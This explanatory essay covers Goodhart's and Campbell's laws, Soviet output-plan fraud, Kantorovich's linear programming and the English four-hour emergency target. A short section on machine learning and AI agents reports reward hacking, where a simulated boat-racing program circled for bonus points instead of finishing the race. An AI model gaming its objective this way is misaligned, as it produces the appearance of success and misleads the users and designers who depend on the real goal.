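# Efficiency Targets, How They Fail, and What This Means for Delegating Optimisation to AI

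## Efficiency, measures and targets

Efficiency is the amount of a wanted result that people obtain for each unit of resource they use. Engineers measure it in kilometres per litre of fuel, and factory managers in tonnes per hour of labour. People can raise it by getting more from the same resources or by using fewer resources for the same result. Organisations usually choose a number that seems to track efficiency, reward people for improving that number, and sometimes find that it has improved while the thing it was meant to measure has got worse. Economists and social scientists have described this pattern since the 1970s, mostly under the name of Goodhart's law, but writers disagree about whether the fault lies with efficiency itself or with the goal people chose for it.

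The ratio of results to costs has no meaning until someone defines both. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the American social psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) describes the sociologist Peter Blau's study of a government employment office. When managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, staff gave quick interviews that did little good. When managers counted job placements instead, staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Each count defines a different "most efficient" interviewer. A count of people who found work only because of the interviewer's help might pick out a third, perhaps a slow worker with few placements.

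What counts as a cost is just as open to choice. The office's budget includes staff hours but not applicants' time, so the office can raise its ratio by having applicants fill in forms that clerks used to complete, even if the total time people spend on forms goes up.

Effectiveness, unlike efficiency, is how far people reach the goal, regardless of the resources they use. An office that places 50 people out of 5,000 with one excellent interviewer may be very efficient, but it is not very effective. A ratio of results to resources doesn't show this difference, because halving both leaves the ratio unchanged.

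### A cost ratio that misleads

A firm has revenue of 100 and costs of 70. Its cost ratio (costs divided by revenue, so lower looks better) is 70%, and its surplus is 30. The firm then drops a service that earns 20 and costs 17.

| | Revenue | Costs | Cost ratio | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole firm | 100 | 70 | 70% | 30 |
| The service it drops | 20 | 17 | 85% | 3 |
| Firm afterwards | 80 | 53 | 66.25% | 27 |

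The ratio has improved by almost four points, but the firm is 3 worse off. Nobody cheated, and every figure is accurate. The service's cost ratio was 85%, higher than the firm's average, so removing it lowered the average. But the service still earned more than it cost. Cutting any service whose cost ratio lies between the firm's average and 100% improves the firm's ratio and shrinks its surplus.

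The problem also gets worse with repetition. Once the average ratio has fallen to 66.25%, a service that runs at 68%, which used to look better than average, looks worse than average. A manager whose bonus depends on the ratio can keep cutting until only the leanest service remains. If that service earns 10 and costs 4, the firm ends with a ratio of 40% but a surplus of only 6.

Dropping the service is right if the firm can move the 17 it saves into its other services and earn its usual return there, about 1.43 for each unit of cost. The 17 then brings in about 24 instead of 20, and the surplus rises to about 34. The ratio is about 67%, slightly worse than the 66.25% the firm gets by cutting the service and not reinvesting the money. A manager who looks only at the ratio would therefore choose not to reinvest, even though that lowers the surplus by 3 and reinvesting would raise it by about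 4.

### From goal to objective function

A goal is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The employment office's goal might be that people out of work find lasting jobs that suit them, which nobody can read off a form. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) puts this difficulty in notation. The goal *G* assigns a value *G(s)* to every possible state *s* of the world. The person in charge, called the regulator, knows too little to act on *G(s)*, so she acts on *M(s)*, another number that she can compute.

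*M* is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal. At this step they lose whatever *M* leaves out. For example, a count of job placements omits whether the job suited the person, whether it lasted past the first month, and how hard the person was to place.

While people only read a proxy, its omissions may do little harm. It becomes a target when someone attaches rewards, penalties or decisions to it. The people it measures then have a reason to change it, and much of its accuracy had depended on their not having one. Campbell notes that Chicago's vote count had elaborate safeguards and its census hardly any, yet people in the region distrusted the vote count and trusted the census. He thought they were right. Votes decided jobs, money and power, so people had always worked at corrupting the count. Nobody had bothered to corrupt the census figures, which had not been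 used for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

His clearest case is an experiment in Texarkana, where a school programme hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind and paid them by each pupil's gain in test scores. An outside evaluator found that the contractors had taught the answers to items on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Most people thought this scandalous, but it is hard to fault as a reading of the contract, which specified test scores but not the learning they were meant to measure.

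The last step is to write the target as an objective function, the formula whose value an optimiser tries to raise or lower. An optimiser is any person or system that searches among possible actions for the ones that score best. Suppose the employment office buys scheduling software and sets it to maximise

score = placements − ½ × complaints.

The formula gives an exact weight to everything in it. Three more placements with five more complaints count as an improvement of half a point. The staff may never have discussed that trade-off, and might reject it if they did. Anything outside the formula has a weight of zero, including whether the jobs last. The office gives up discretion by using the formula. A clerk with a placement target still knows what the office is for, and can decide to spend an hour with someone who has little chance of a job. A modern AI system may also have a fair idea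 of what employment offices are for, but it earns no points for acting on that idea.

None of these losses has to make a metric useless. Manheim (2020) acknowledges in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that metrics help people to measure systems and motivate work. Researchers have also built formal models to separate the cases where optimising a proxy serves the goal from those where it does harm. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi review and continue this work in *On the strength of Goodhart's law*.

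### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The British economist Charles Goodhart was working at the Bank of England in 1971, when the authorities there adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper he gave at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 (reprinted as Goodhart, 1984), he described operating it as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account apparently by Goodhart himself, explains what he had noticed. Central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so each steered by the measure of the money supply that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property crash could explain some of this, but they could not easily explain why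 the breakdown seemed worst in the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

Goodhart remarked in Sydney that any pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The account on Central Bank Online calls this a humorous aside based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, but gives two reasons why it holds so often. First, people affected by a target change their behaviour to meet it. This is close to the American economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that past correlations are a poor guide to a new policy because people adapt to the policy. Second, authorities that have announced a target want to show success, and may look away when they notice someone manipulating the figures.

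Goodhart's sentence is false as a universal law, though his words "tend to" allow for exceptions. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* quotes an objection from the economics writer Noah Smith, that people who wash their hands more catch fewer infectious diseases. Governments have put pressure on that regularity for control purposes, through rules for kitchen staff and lessons in schools, and it still holds. Hand-washing itself prevents infection, so making people do more of it works. If a health inspector rewarded kitchens for the number of ticks on a hand-washing chart, the chart might become unreliable, as the money supply did when it was made a target.

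Campbell came to his version through evaluating social programmes. He wanted governments to test reforms as scientists test hypotheses, and he worried about the statistics those tests would use. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. He speaks of "these two laws", one covering damage to the indicator and the other damage to the activity it measures. His example of police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, shows both. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could fail to record complaints, which would make the number less accurate. They could also undermine justice by bargaining with a burglar caught in the act, who could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of other unsolved burglaries.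 The legal scholar Jerome Skolnick, who studied the practice, believed that many burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed. Campbell took such evidence seriously but fairly described it as mostly anecdotal.

Campbell presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, the year before the Sydney conference. Manheim and Garrabrant think his law arguably has precedence over Goodhart's, and Manheim treats the two men as having noticed the problem independently, with Campbell noticing it first.

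Neither of them wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the spread of auditing through British universities. Strathern was restating a point that Keith Hoskin, a historian of accounting, had made the year before, and her immediate subject was examinations. In the passage that Unintended Consequences reproduces, she describes a 1792 proposal at Cambridge to mark every answer with a number so that examiners could rank the candidates. She adds that the more everyone expects good examination results, the less well the results distinguish between candidates.

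Her wording is broader than Goodhart's but claims less than Campbell's in one respect, because it concerns only the measure. If every student works harder because the examination matters, the marks may bunch together and separate the students poorly, but the students may still have learned more. A target can therefore do good even when it ruins the statistic, and checking whether it has done good requires some evidence about the goal other than the target itself.

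### Optimisers, trained models and agents

How much this matters depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how widely a person or system searches for ways to improve a score. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as a threshold: the regulator allows only states in which *M(s)* is at least *c*, and a higher *c* leaves fewer states to choose from. A supervisor at the employment office who tries four rotas in a year will probably find one that raises placements by ordinary means. A program that tries a million schedules will also find the ones that raise placements by never booking an interview with anyone over fifty. Both use the same proxy, but it is good enough only for the supervisor's smaller search.

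Machine-learning systems are products of this kind of search. Programmers choose a score and let a procedure adjust the system's internal numbers until the score stops improving, instead of writing out the system's behaviour themselves. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) uses one of the simplest examples. A statistician has past data on people and their outcomes, such as whether they repaid a loan. The procedure picks the weight for each piece of data that minimises the sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual outcomes, plus a penalty for large weights. If later applicants know the formula, they have most reason to alter the data that carry the largest weights.

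Other systems learn by trial and error, receiving points for their actions and shifting towards whatever earned more. The trade publication TDWI (2026) repeats a well-known case in which a program learning to race a simulated boat drove in circles collecting bonus points and did not complete the race. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers or users did not intend.

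An AI agent is a system that works on a task over many steps with some independence. Most current agents consist of a language model (a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of it) and software tools. The agent reads files, runs commands, checks the results and chooses its next action. Developers use scores to train the model, and a user may then give the agent another score to improve as its task, such as the time a program takes to run. Each time a user does this, the agent starts a new search for ways to improve the score, working in the user's own files with whatever permissions it has.

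## Soviet output plans and the attempt to compute the best plan

A Soviet factory director was in much the same position as such an agent. His superiors gave him an output target, he had some freedom in how he met it, and his pay and reputation depended on whether he did. The Soviet state ran most of its economy on such targets from the late 1920s until the late 1980s, and its archives hold unusually detailed evidence of how people respond to them. A Soviet mathematician also invented a way to compute the best plan, but his method helped the economy far less than he had hoped.

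### How a plan reached the factory

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set priorities for the whole country. Planners translated these into quotas for each ministry and region, and the ministries and regions split their quotas among factories, farms and offices. Most production quotas were in roubles, at prices the planners fixed, while quotas for farm and forest products were in weight or volume (Mark Harrison, *Forging Success*, 2009).

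Planners counted in tonnes and roubles largely because they could not calculate anything more detailed. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, by the data scientist Said (2016), describes their work, drawing on a 1973 book on Soviet planning. Until the 1960s, administrators balanced each good's supply against demand by hand. They often tracked only the 10,000 most important commodities, and grouped thousands of types of steel tube into a few classes, each with a total tonnage. When they raised the target for one good, they typically raised its direct suppliers' targets but not those of the suppliers' own suppliers. Factories then stood idle waiting for materials.

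Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Socialist planning after the collapse of the Soviet Union*, cite an estimate that in the mid-1980s Gosplan, the state planning committee, still drew up balances for only 2,000 goods a year. The supply agency and the ministries brought the number to about 200,000, but the economy produced 24 million different items. A factory could therefore fulfil its plan without making what its customers needed.

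Crude output totals were good enough as targets at first. Cottrell and Cockshott, who defend socialist planning but criticise the Soviet version, credit it with building heavy industry and an arms industry able to defeat Nazi Germany, in much less time than any capitalist economy had needed. They concede that the toll was very high, and it included a famine in the early 1930s that killed millions. The economy was still simple, the plans named few key targets, and the state could reach those by using more labour and materials even when supplies did not match needs. The state later had striking successes in space by giving that sector priority, but it could not do this for every sector, and consumer goods received only the resources left over.

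Because the early plans set targets in tonnes of steel and coal, officials came to treat steel and coal as ends in themselves, a habit that outlasted those plans. But people want steel to make things like tractors and bridges. An economy that makes the same tractors from less steel has become more efficient, yet its steelworks would be judged to have failed under a target for tonnes of steel.

### Heavy sheet, late rushes and modest claims

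The most famous story about Soviet targets is about a factory that met its tonnage target by making one gigantic nail. It comes from a cartoon published around 1960 in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. In the caption, someone asks who needs such a nail and is told that it hardly matters, because the factory has fulfilled its nail plan with it.

In *The Soviet Economic System* (1977), the economist Alec Nove reported that Soviet sheet steel was heavy and thick, and that factories made glass too heavy and paper too thick when their plans were in tonnes. A steel mill that accepted orders for thin sheet risked missing its tonnage target. Nove called many such examples semi-anecdotal, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev himself complained in 1959 that factories made heavy chandeliers because their plan was in tonnes, and made sofas too large because their plan was in roubles.

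As the sofa example suggests, changing the unit did not solve the problem. Before 1965 the main indicator in roubles was gross output, which included the cost of unfinished goods. An enterprise could therefore meet its plan by finishing few products and accumulating half-made ones, according to *Soviet Planning*, a draft monograph by Kushnirsky, an émigré who had worked at a Soviet planning institute for almost 14 years. A 1965 reform replaced gross output with sales revenue to give customers more influence, but Kushnirsky concludes that it failed to achieve its goals.

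Russian also has a word, *shturmovshchina* or "storming", for the rush at the end of each plan period. In the usual account, workers idled for the first weeks and then met the plan in a burst. Harrison suspects that much of the rush existed only in factories' reports. At the end of August 1943 the director of a tank factory in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, reported fulfilling the month's plan, but the factory did not complete it until 15 September. On the last day of September it therefore still had 44% of its September plan to do. On 2 October the director reported that the factory had fulfilled 100.3% of that plan, and the minister awarded it third prize in a national competition. Workers who heard of the prize were indignant because they knew they had not earned it. They finished the September plan in the middle of October.

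When managers count some of next month's output early, the monthly figures look the same as if workers had rushed to meet the plan. Harrison leaves open whether this rushing, known as storming, ever existed or whether managers invented it to explain their reports. His files do contain evidence of rushed work, or at least of unfinished work. Builders in Chelyabinsk reported completing more than half of the 1960 housing plan in December alone. In the last days of that month, the city's leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks that lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof.

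Exceeding the plan by too much was also risky, because planners tended to base next year's quota on this year's result, a practice economists call the ratchet principle. A factory that reached 110% of its plan one year might need the same output the next year just to meet the new one, so the safest result was slightly over 100%. Harrison finds signs of this caution among managers who made up their figures and could have claimed almost anything. Although the rewards for overfulfilment were generous, in the 16 cases where the files give the total, the lowest claim was 100% and the median was 100.9%.

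### False accounting

The Soviet term for output that existed only in reports was *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Most cases involved a conspiracy, because other people knew the truth and had to sign the reports. On 16 July 1946 the government issued a secret decree against the practice, blaming prosecutors and courts for their leniency. From October 1946 to January 1947 the courts heard 129 cases against 249 people and convicted 242. Most went to prison, and four received death sentences. Prosecutions then dwindled, and by June 1947 the justice minister of the Russian republic was asking to stop his monthly reports because there were hardly any new cases.

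129 cases is a small number for a country with tens of thousands of farms and factories. Harrison also studied 88 proven cases from 1943 to 1962 in the files of the party's investigators, and concluded that undetected cheating was pervasive but low-level.

He infers this from how few small lies appear in the records. In the 39 cases where the files give the size of the lie, the median is 22% of the plan in the court cases and 16% in the party's, and only five cases involved less than about 4%. Harrison compares them with a review of surveys of scientists, in which about 2% admitted to falsifying data and up to a third admitted to lesser tricks such as dropping data points. If Soviet managers were no more honest than scientists, small lies should have far outnumbered big ones, and nearly all the small ones must have escaped notice. The files alone don't prove this, because small lies would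 also be missing if managers had seldom told any. His reading is persuasive because former Soviet officials and managers surveyed during the 1980s reported that falsification was common but that people kept it small because large lies were dangerous.

Harrison explains why managers mixed real work with lying. Each extra tonne of real output takes more effort than the last, and each extra tonne of invented output takes more favours and risk. The easiest way for a manager to report that he has fulfilled the plan is to mix the two so that producing one more tonne would be as much trouble as inventing one more. In this model, a higher target makes managers both produce more and lie more, so the pressure does yield some real goods. A bad harvest makes farm managers produce less and lie more.

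Like the central bankers in Goodhart's account, the authorities had reasons to ignore the problem. Local party officials were promoted when the farms and factories in their districts met the plan. If a plan was impossible, a false report also spared the leadership from admitting a mistake. Party investigators settled nearly all their cases with a reprimand or a demotion.

Nove argued in 1956 that false reports would exaggerate the level of Soviet output but probably not its growth, because managers had no reason to falsify more in one year than in another. Harrison disagrees. The party's cases of false reporting peaked during the war, in 1952 and, most sharply, in 1960. Investigators' shifting priorities may explain part of these peaks, but he thinks managers also copied one another.

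### Meat in Ryazan

The 1960 peak followed Khrushchev's campaign to catch up with the United States in meat production, which meant roughly tripling Soviet output. In *Scandal in Riazan*, Gorlizki (2013) uses party archives to reconstruct what happened in Ryazan, a farming region south-east of Moscow. The region had delivered 48,400 tonnes of meat in 1958 and had a quota of 51,000 for 1959. On 30 December 1958 its party conference pledged 75,000. Within days an official arrived from Moscow and asked, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf, for 150,000 tonnes, nearly three times the quota. Aleksei Larionov, the regional party leader, agreed, and the pledge appeared on the front page of *Pravda*.

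In December 1959 Ryazan announced that it had delivered the full 150,000 tonnes. Investigators later found that it had produced 60,000 tonnes, which was still 24% more than the year before. The campaign had also led to the slaughter of hundreds of thousands of cattle.

Most of the difference came from three tricks. Agents bought 39,500 tonnes of meat elsewhere for 237 million roubles and submitted it as Ryazan's own. Some of it came from shops in Moscow, the city that Ryazan was supposed to feed. Another 31,200 tonnes was live cattle that farms were allowed to count by weight and then keep for fattening. Farms counted some of these animals twice and invented others. The last 16,800 tonnes, which Gorlizki thinks is an underestimate, existed only on false receipts. On paper, shops sold meat back to the farms, which delivered it again as new. Together with the real output, these amounts total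 147,500 tonnes.

More than a quarter of the claimed total was meat that had been bought legally, so it was recorded without lying to the accountants but added no food. Farms, shops, procurement offices and accountants had to cooperate on the false receipts. Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked in one district's procurement office, wrote to Moscow that all the paperwork was in order and asked where the meat was. The district party secretary then organised a meeting at which 13 speakers attacked Evtiukhin, and more than 60 local dignitaries signed a denial.

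Pressure from above explains only part of the fraud. Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, a similar region whose leader also bullied his subordinates to try to lead the country in meat production, but where deception stayed modest. He attributes the difference to personal ties. Larionov had worked with his district secretaries for about a decade, and many of them had already covered up false milk figures, while officials in Kirov did not know one another well enough to share such a risk. Two regions are thin evidence for a general theory, but they suggest that similar targets can lead to very different amounts of cheating. *The Tula's «Ryazan affair»* (Kometchikov, 2022) describes a parallel case in the Tula region.

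The campaign left Ryazan's collective farms with almost 350 million roubles of debt. Larionov had meanwhile pledged 200,000 tonnes for 1960. He killed himself that September, on the eve of his dismissal. According to Time's *The Breadline Society*, Khrushchev later admitted to Soviet leaders that the country did not have enough food, although people were still eating better than under Stalin.

### Kantorovich's method

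Leonid Kantorovich, a mathematician in Leningrad, had been trying to improve planning since before the war. In 1938 engineers from a plywood trust asked him how to share out different kinds of wood among cutting machines that worked at different speeds. In a 1939 booklet he published a general method, now called linear programming. It finds the plan with the highest total value when each product uses fixed amounts of scarce resources.

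Suppose a steel mill rolls thick and thin sheet. Each thick sheet takes 2 units of steel and 1 of labour, and each thin sheet takes 1 of steel and 2 of labour. The mill has 100 units of steel and 110 of labour. Users value a thick sheet at 2 and a thin one at 3. If the mill makes *a* thick sheets and *b* thin ones, its problem is to maximise

2*a* + 3*b*

while keeping within its limits:

2*a* + *b* ≤ 100 (steel)

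*a* + 2*b* ≤ 110 (labour)

Neither *a* nor *b* can be negative. On a graph, these limits enclose a four-sided area of possible plans. Since every line is straight, at least one corner is a best plan, so we only need to compare the corners. One corner is the plan to make nothing, and the table gives the other three. A unit of steel weighs a tonne, and each sheet weighs as much as the steel in it.

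| Plan | Labour used | Tonnes | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 thick, 40 thin | 110 | 100 | 180 |
| 50 thick, no thin | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| No thick, 55 thin | 110 | 55 | 165 |

The best plan is 30 thick sheets and 40 thin ones, worth 180. If the mill's target is instead 100 tonnes, the formula becomes 2*a* + *b*, and every plan that uses up the steel scores the same. The manager can meet this target with 50 thick sheets, which take less than half the labour, so his tonnes per unit of labour more than double. But users get output worth 100 instead of 180. A manager who made only thin sheets would reach 55% of his target, even though his output would be worth 165.

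Kantorovich's method also gives each resource a shadow price, which is the amount by which the best total would rise if the mill had one more unit of that resource. To find the shadow prices here, look for a steel price *s* and a labour price *l* at which the resources in each sheet cost exactly what the sheet is worth:

2*s* + *l* = 2

*s* + 2*l* = 3

The solution is *s* = 1/3 and *l* = 4/3. With one more unit of labour, the mill could make slightly less thick sheet and slightly more thin, raising the total value from 180 to 181⅓. One more unit of steel would add only ⅓. Labour is the tighter constraint, so a planner with money to spend should hire before buying steel, unless a unit of labour costs more than four times as much as a unit of steel.

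Managers can use these prices without seeing the rest of the plan. If an engineer proposes a medium sheet that takes 1.5 units of each resource, those resources are worth 2.5 at shadow prices, so the mill should make the sheet only if users value it at more than that. Under the tonnage target, the shadow prices would be 1 for steel and 0 for labour, because extra labour would not raise the score, however much thin sheet it could make.

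Kantorovich wanted to extend the method from single factories to the whole economy. He sent Gosplan a proposal during the war, and in 1944 a senior official there replied that it had no practical use in Gosplan's work. By Kantorovich's account, one economist objected that "the fascist Pareto", an Italian economist, also talked about optima. Kantorovich's standing recovered after Stalin's death, and he won the Lenin Prize in 1965 and the Nobel prize in economics in 1975.

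### Why computing did not rescue planning

By the late 1960s, economists and computer scientists were applying linear programming to parts of Soviet industry. Said describes a steel problem with 60,000 customers, 10,000 types of product and 500 producers, and judges that such work improved efficiency modestly. But the work was limited to a few industries. Politicians kept inefficient cement factories open when calculations indicated that they should close. According to Kushnirsky, Gosplan never put modelling results directly into its plans, although its officials could take them into account.

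Enterprise managers resisted too, because of their targets. Cottrell and Cockshott cite a study of the automated management systems that the state introduced from the late 1960s. The designers wanted minimal stocks and realistic estimates of capacity, but managers wanted to hoard supplies and understate capacity because both made the next plan easier to meet.

An optimiser that works from their reports will calculate correctly and still give a bad answer. Suppose the steel mill's manager claims to have 80 units of labour when he has 110. The best plan on those figures is 40 thick sheets and 20 thin ones, worth 140 instead of the 180 he could have produced. The manager gets an easy year, with 30 units of labour in reserve. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes the general point in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that planners can allow for random errors in their data,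 at some risk, but have no good mathematical remedy for people who lie about what they have.

Shalizi's main argument concerns the size of the problem. With *n* quantities to choose, *m* limits and an acceptable error of ε, the best general algorithms he knew of are certain to finish in a number of steps proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/ε).

If the number of limits grows along with the number of quantities, computing time grows roughly as the number of quantities to the power 3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. In 1983 the Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products. Shalizi supposes, generously, that a desktop computer could solve a problem with that many variables in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With a thousand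 locations, there are 12 billion variables, and the computation takes roughly a thousand years. Accepting a less exact answer hardly helps, because computing time depends only on the logarithm of the permitted error. Computing only the shadow prices and letting firms trade at them would not help either, since as far as anyone knows, those prices are just as hard to compute.

The thousand-year estimate assumes a desktop computer, and Shalizi accepts that faster machines will eventually bring it down. Other difficulties depend less on computing speed. Linear programming assumes that the thousandth item costs as much to make as the first, but a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs fuel and a crew whether it carries one passenger or a hundred. No general method efficiently solves large problems with fixed costs like these.

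The planners also needed an objective function, which the steel mill example took as given. The mill's best plan stays the same as long as a thick sheet is worth between half and twice as much as a thin one. If planners value a thick sheet at even slightly more than twice a thin one, the best plan becomes 50 thick sheets and no thin ones, the same output the tonnage target produced. In the real steel industry, Said writes, administrators set the value of each commodity on no clear principle, so the mathematicians were maximising totals that made little sense.

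Kantorovich avoided the question by fixing the proportions in advance, such as three nappies for every towel, and maximising the number of complete sets. But someone still has to choose the proportions. Shalizi argues that no one, not even a dictator, has real preferences over 12 million products in a thousand places. If citizens vote on a summary of the plan, officials have to fill in the details, and those choices also depend on what they value.

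Shalizi thinks planners would need feedback even if they did agree on a formula, because people often dislike what they thought they wanted. Markets provide this feedback through what does and doesn't sell. But he also criticises markets left to themselves, because they respond only to wants backed by money, so the whims of the rich in effect outweigh the needs of the poor. He thinks planning works within a firm partly because a firm has a clear, narrow objective in profit, while a whole economy has no equivalent.

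### A plan that is good enough

Cottrell and Cockshott had already defended computed planning in 1993, against Nove and other critics. They accept that planners need full detail and that older methods could not supply it. A standard method for working out how much labour goes into each of 10 million products, directly and through its materials, would take even a fast computer of the time more than 30,000 years. But most products use only a small fraction of the others. If each has about 630 direct inputs, nearly all the entries in the table of inputs are zero and a program can skip them. Repeated approximation then gives the answer in about a minute.

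In Cottrell and Cockshott's proposal, planners start from a list of final goods, work back to the materials and labour required, and check whether the economy has enough. If it does not, they trim the list and try again, or use an algorithm that searches for the closest feasible plan. The search can stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. Cottrell and Cockshott accept this because no real market finds the best plan either.

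The two calculations therefore conflict less than they appear to. Shalizi's formula gives the amount of computation needed to find a plan guaranteed to be close to the best one, and Cottrell and Cockshott give up that guarantee. Their argument makes it plausible that a large computer could produce a consistent, detailed plan, which Gosplan never managed. Their paper does not estimate how far such a plan would fall short of the best one.

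They also offer a way to choose what to produce without a formula for social welfare. Citizens would vote on broad divisions, such as how much labour should go to health care. For consumer goods, workers would receive tokens for the hours they work, and planners would price each good so that demand matches supply. If people pay 12 hours' worth of tokens for a coat that took 10 hours to make, the planners expand production of coats. If they pay only 8, the planners cut it. This provides much of the feedback that Shalizi asks for, and would eventually have revealed the problem with the thick sheet, at least where the final customers were shoppers paying with tokens.

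The scheme is weaker against false reports. Cottrell and Cockshott list monitoring, rewards and sanctions among the things a planned economy needs, but their feasibility calculations take the factories' data as given. They would send more labour and machinery to enterprises that make goods people want with few hours of work. This rewards real savings but also gives directors a reason to report fewer hours than their workers put in.

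## England's four-hour target in emergency departments

False reporting also became a worry in England in the early 2000s, when Tony Blair's government began managing public hospitals through published targets, and managers who missed them risked losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this regime "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet planning. One of its best-known targets required hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge nearly every emergency patient within four hours of arrival. Hospitals gamed this target in several ways, but it also seems to have saved lives.

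### The rule and its penalties

The government announced the policy in 2000. From December 2004 hospitals had to meet the four-hour limit for 98% of emergency patients, and in November 2010 the government lowered this to 95%. The limit covers a patient's whole time in the department, including examination and treatment, so a patient whom a doctor sees at once can still exceed it.

From 2001, officials also gave each hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals) a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The rating depended on about 50 kinds of target, and a few key ones counted most. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the last ratings came out in July 2005. The four-hour target remained in place after the ratings ended.

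Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, report that in 2011–12 a hospital that missed the 95% threshold in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who had stayed more than four hours. It earned about $140 for treating an average emergency patient. Hospitals installed software that tracked every patient's time and changed the colour of the screen as the limit approached, and most departments employed someone to monitor the times and warn the doctors.

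### How hospitals gamed it

In the official figures, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, even though more people were attending. But in 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, while 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 19 percentage points.

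Bevan and Hood collected evidence of several tricks. Surveys by the British Medical Association found that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. A related target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for every emergency patient they admitted. Some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

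The clearest harm they report came from a different waiting target. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, according to the hospital's incident forms.

Bevan and Hood could not say how common gaming was, because nobody systematically audited the figures. Much of the data came from the organisations the government was rating, and ministers, like Soviet officials, had little reason to look for problems. Bevan and Hood therefore left open how much of the dramatic improvement in reported performance was real.

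They also counted a spike in departures at the four-hour mark as gaming. On Gruber and colleagues' graph of waiting times, the number of patients leaving jumps just before four hours and then drops sharply. Data from a large American hospital show no such spike. The target almost certainly caused it, but staff could have produced it by entering false times, by admitting patients to a ward to end their recorded wait, or by treating people faster.

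False times explain little of it. If staff often changed times such as 4:05 to 3:59, some final digits would appear too often in the records. Gruber and colleagues tested for this and estimate that staff misrecorded fewer than 1% of times. In addition, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12 and faced fines that they could have avoided by falsifying slightly more times.

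### What happened to the patients

The target applied everywhere in England, and nobody had collected systematic data on waits before it began, so researchers could not compare hospitals with and without it, or the years before and after. Gruber and colleagues used the spike instead. They had records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, linked to death records.

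The researchers counted the patients who left in each ten-minute interval and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the stretch from 180 to 400 minutes, where they expected the target to matter. They then extended the curve across that gap to estimate when patients would have left without the target. They ended the gap at 400 minutes because the surplus of departures before four hours, compared with the curve, then matched the shortfall after it. By this estimate, patients within the gap left 21 minutes sooner on average, which shortened their stay by 8%. Those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours left 59 minutes sooner.

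The effect on deaths is harder to estimate because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Moving them into the fourth hour raises the death rate among people who leave in that hour, even if leaving sooner makes no difference to anyone's health. To take invented numbers, suppose that without the target 100 patients would leave in the fourth hour, of whom 2% would die within 30 days. The target adds 50 patients who would have left later, and 4% of those would die. If the target has no effect on health, the death rate for the combined group is

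(100 × 2% + 50 × 4%) / 150 ≈ 2.7%.

If the actual death rate is 2.3%, the target has lowered it by about 0.4 percentage points. Gruber and colleagues made this comparison with real death rates, using a second smooth curve to estimate what the rates would have been without the target. They also found a fall of 0.4 points, which meant 14% fewer deaths within 30 days. They estimate that the target saved 17,800 lives in 2012–13. Deaths within a year were only 3.1% lower, mainly because many more of these patients die in a year than in a month.

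The same method shows that the target distorted medical decisions. A patient's chance of being admitted rose by 4.6 percentage points, about 12%. The researchers found no significant rise in the number of procedures or the length of hospital stays, so hospitals probably admitted many of these patients just to meet the target. The government still paid for these admissions, and 30-day spending per patient rose by about 5%. If the benefit lasted only a year, each year of life saved cost about $43,000, just above the $28,000 to $42,000 that the British health service typically treated as good value.

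Extra admissions, rather than shorter waits, might have saved the lives, so Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients. Waiting times and mortality fell more for patients with more dangerous diagnoses, but their admissions did not rise more. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but reduced deaths by about as much. Deaths from strokes and from heart and lung disease fell, while deaths from cancer, for which an hour's delay rarely matters, did not. On VoxEU, the researchers acknowledge that these comparisons strongly suggest, but do not prove, that shorter waits reduced deaths.

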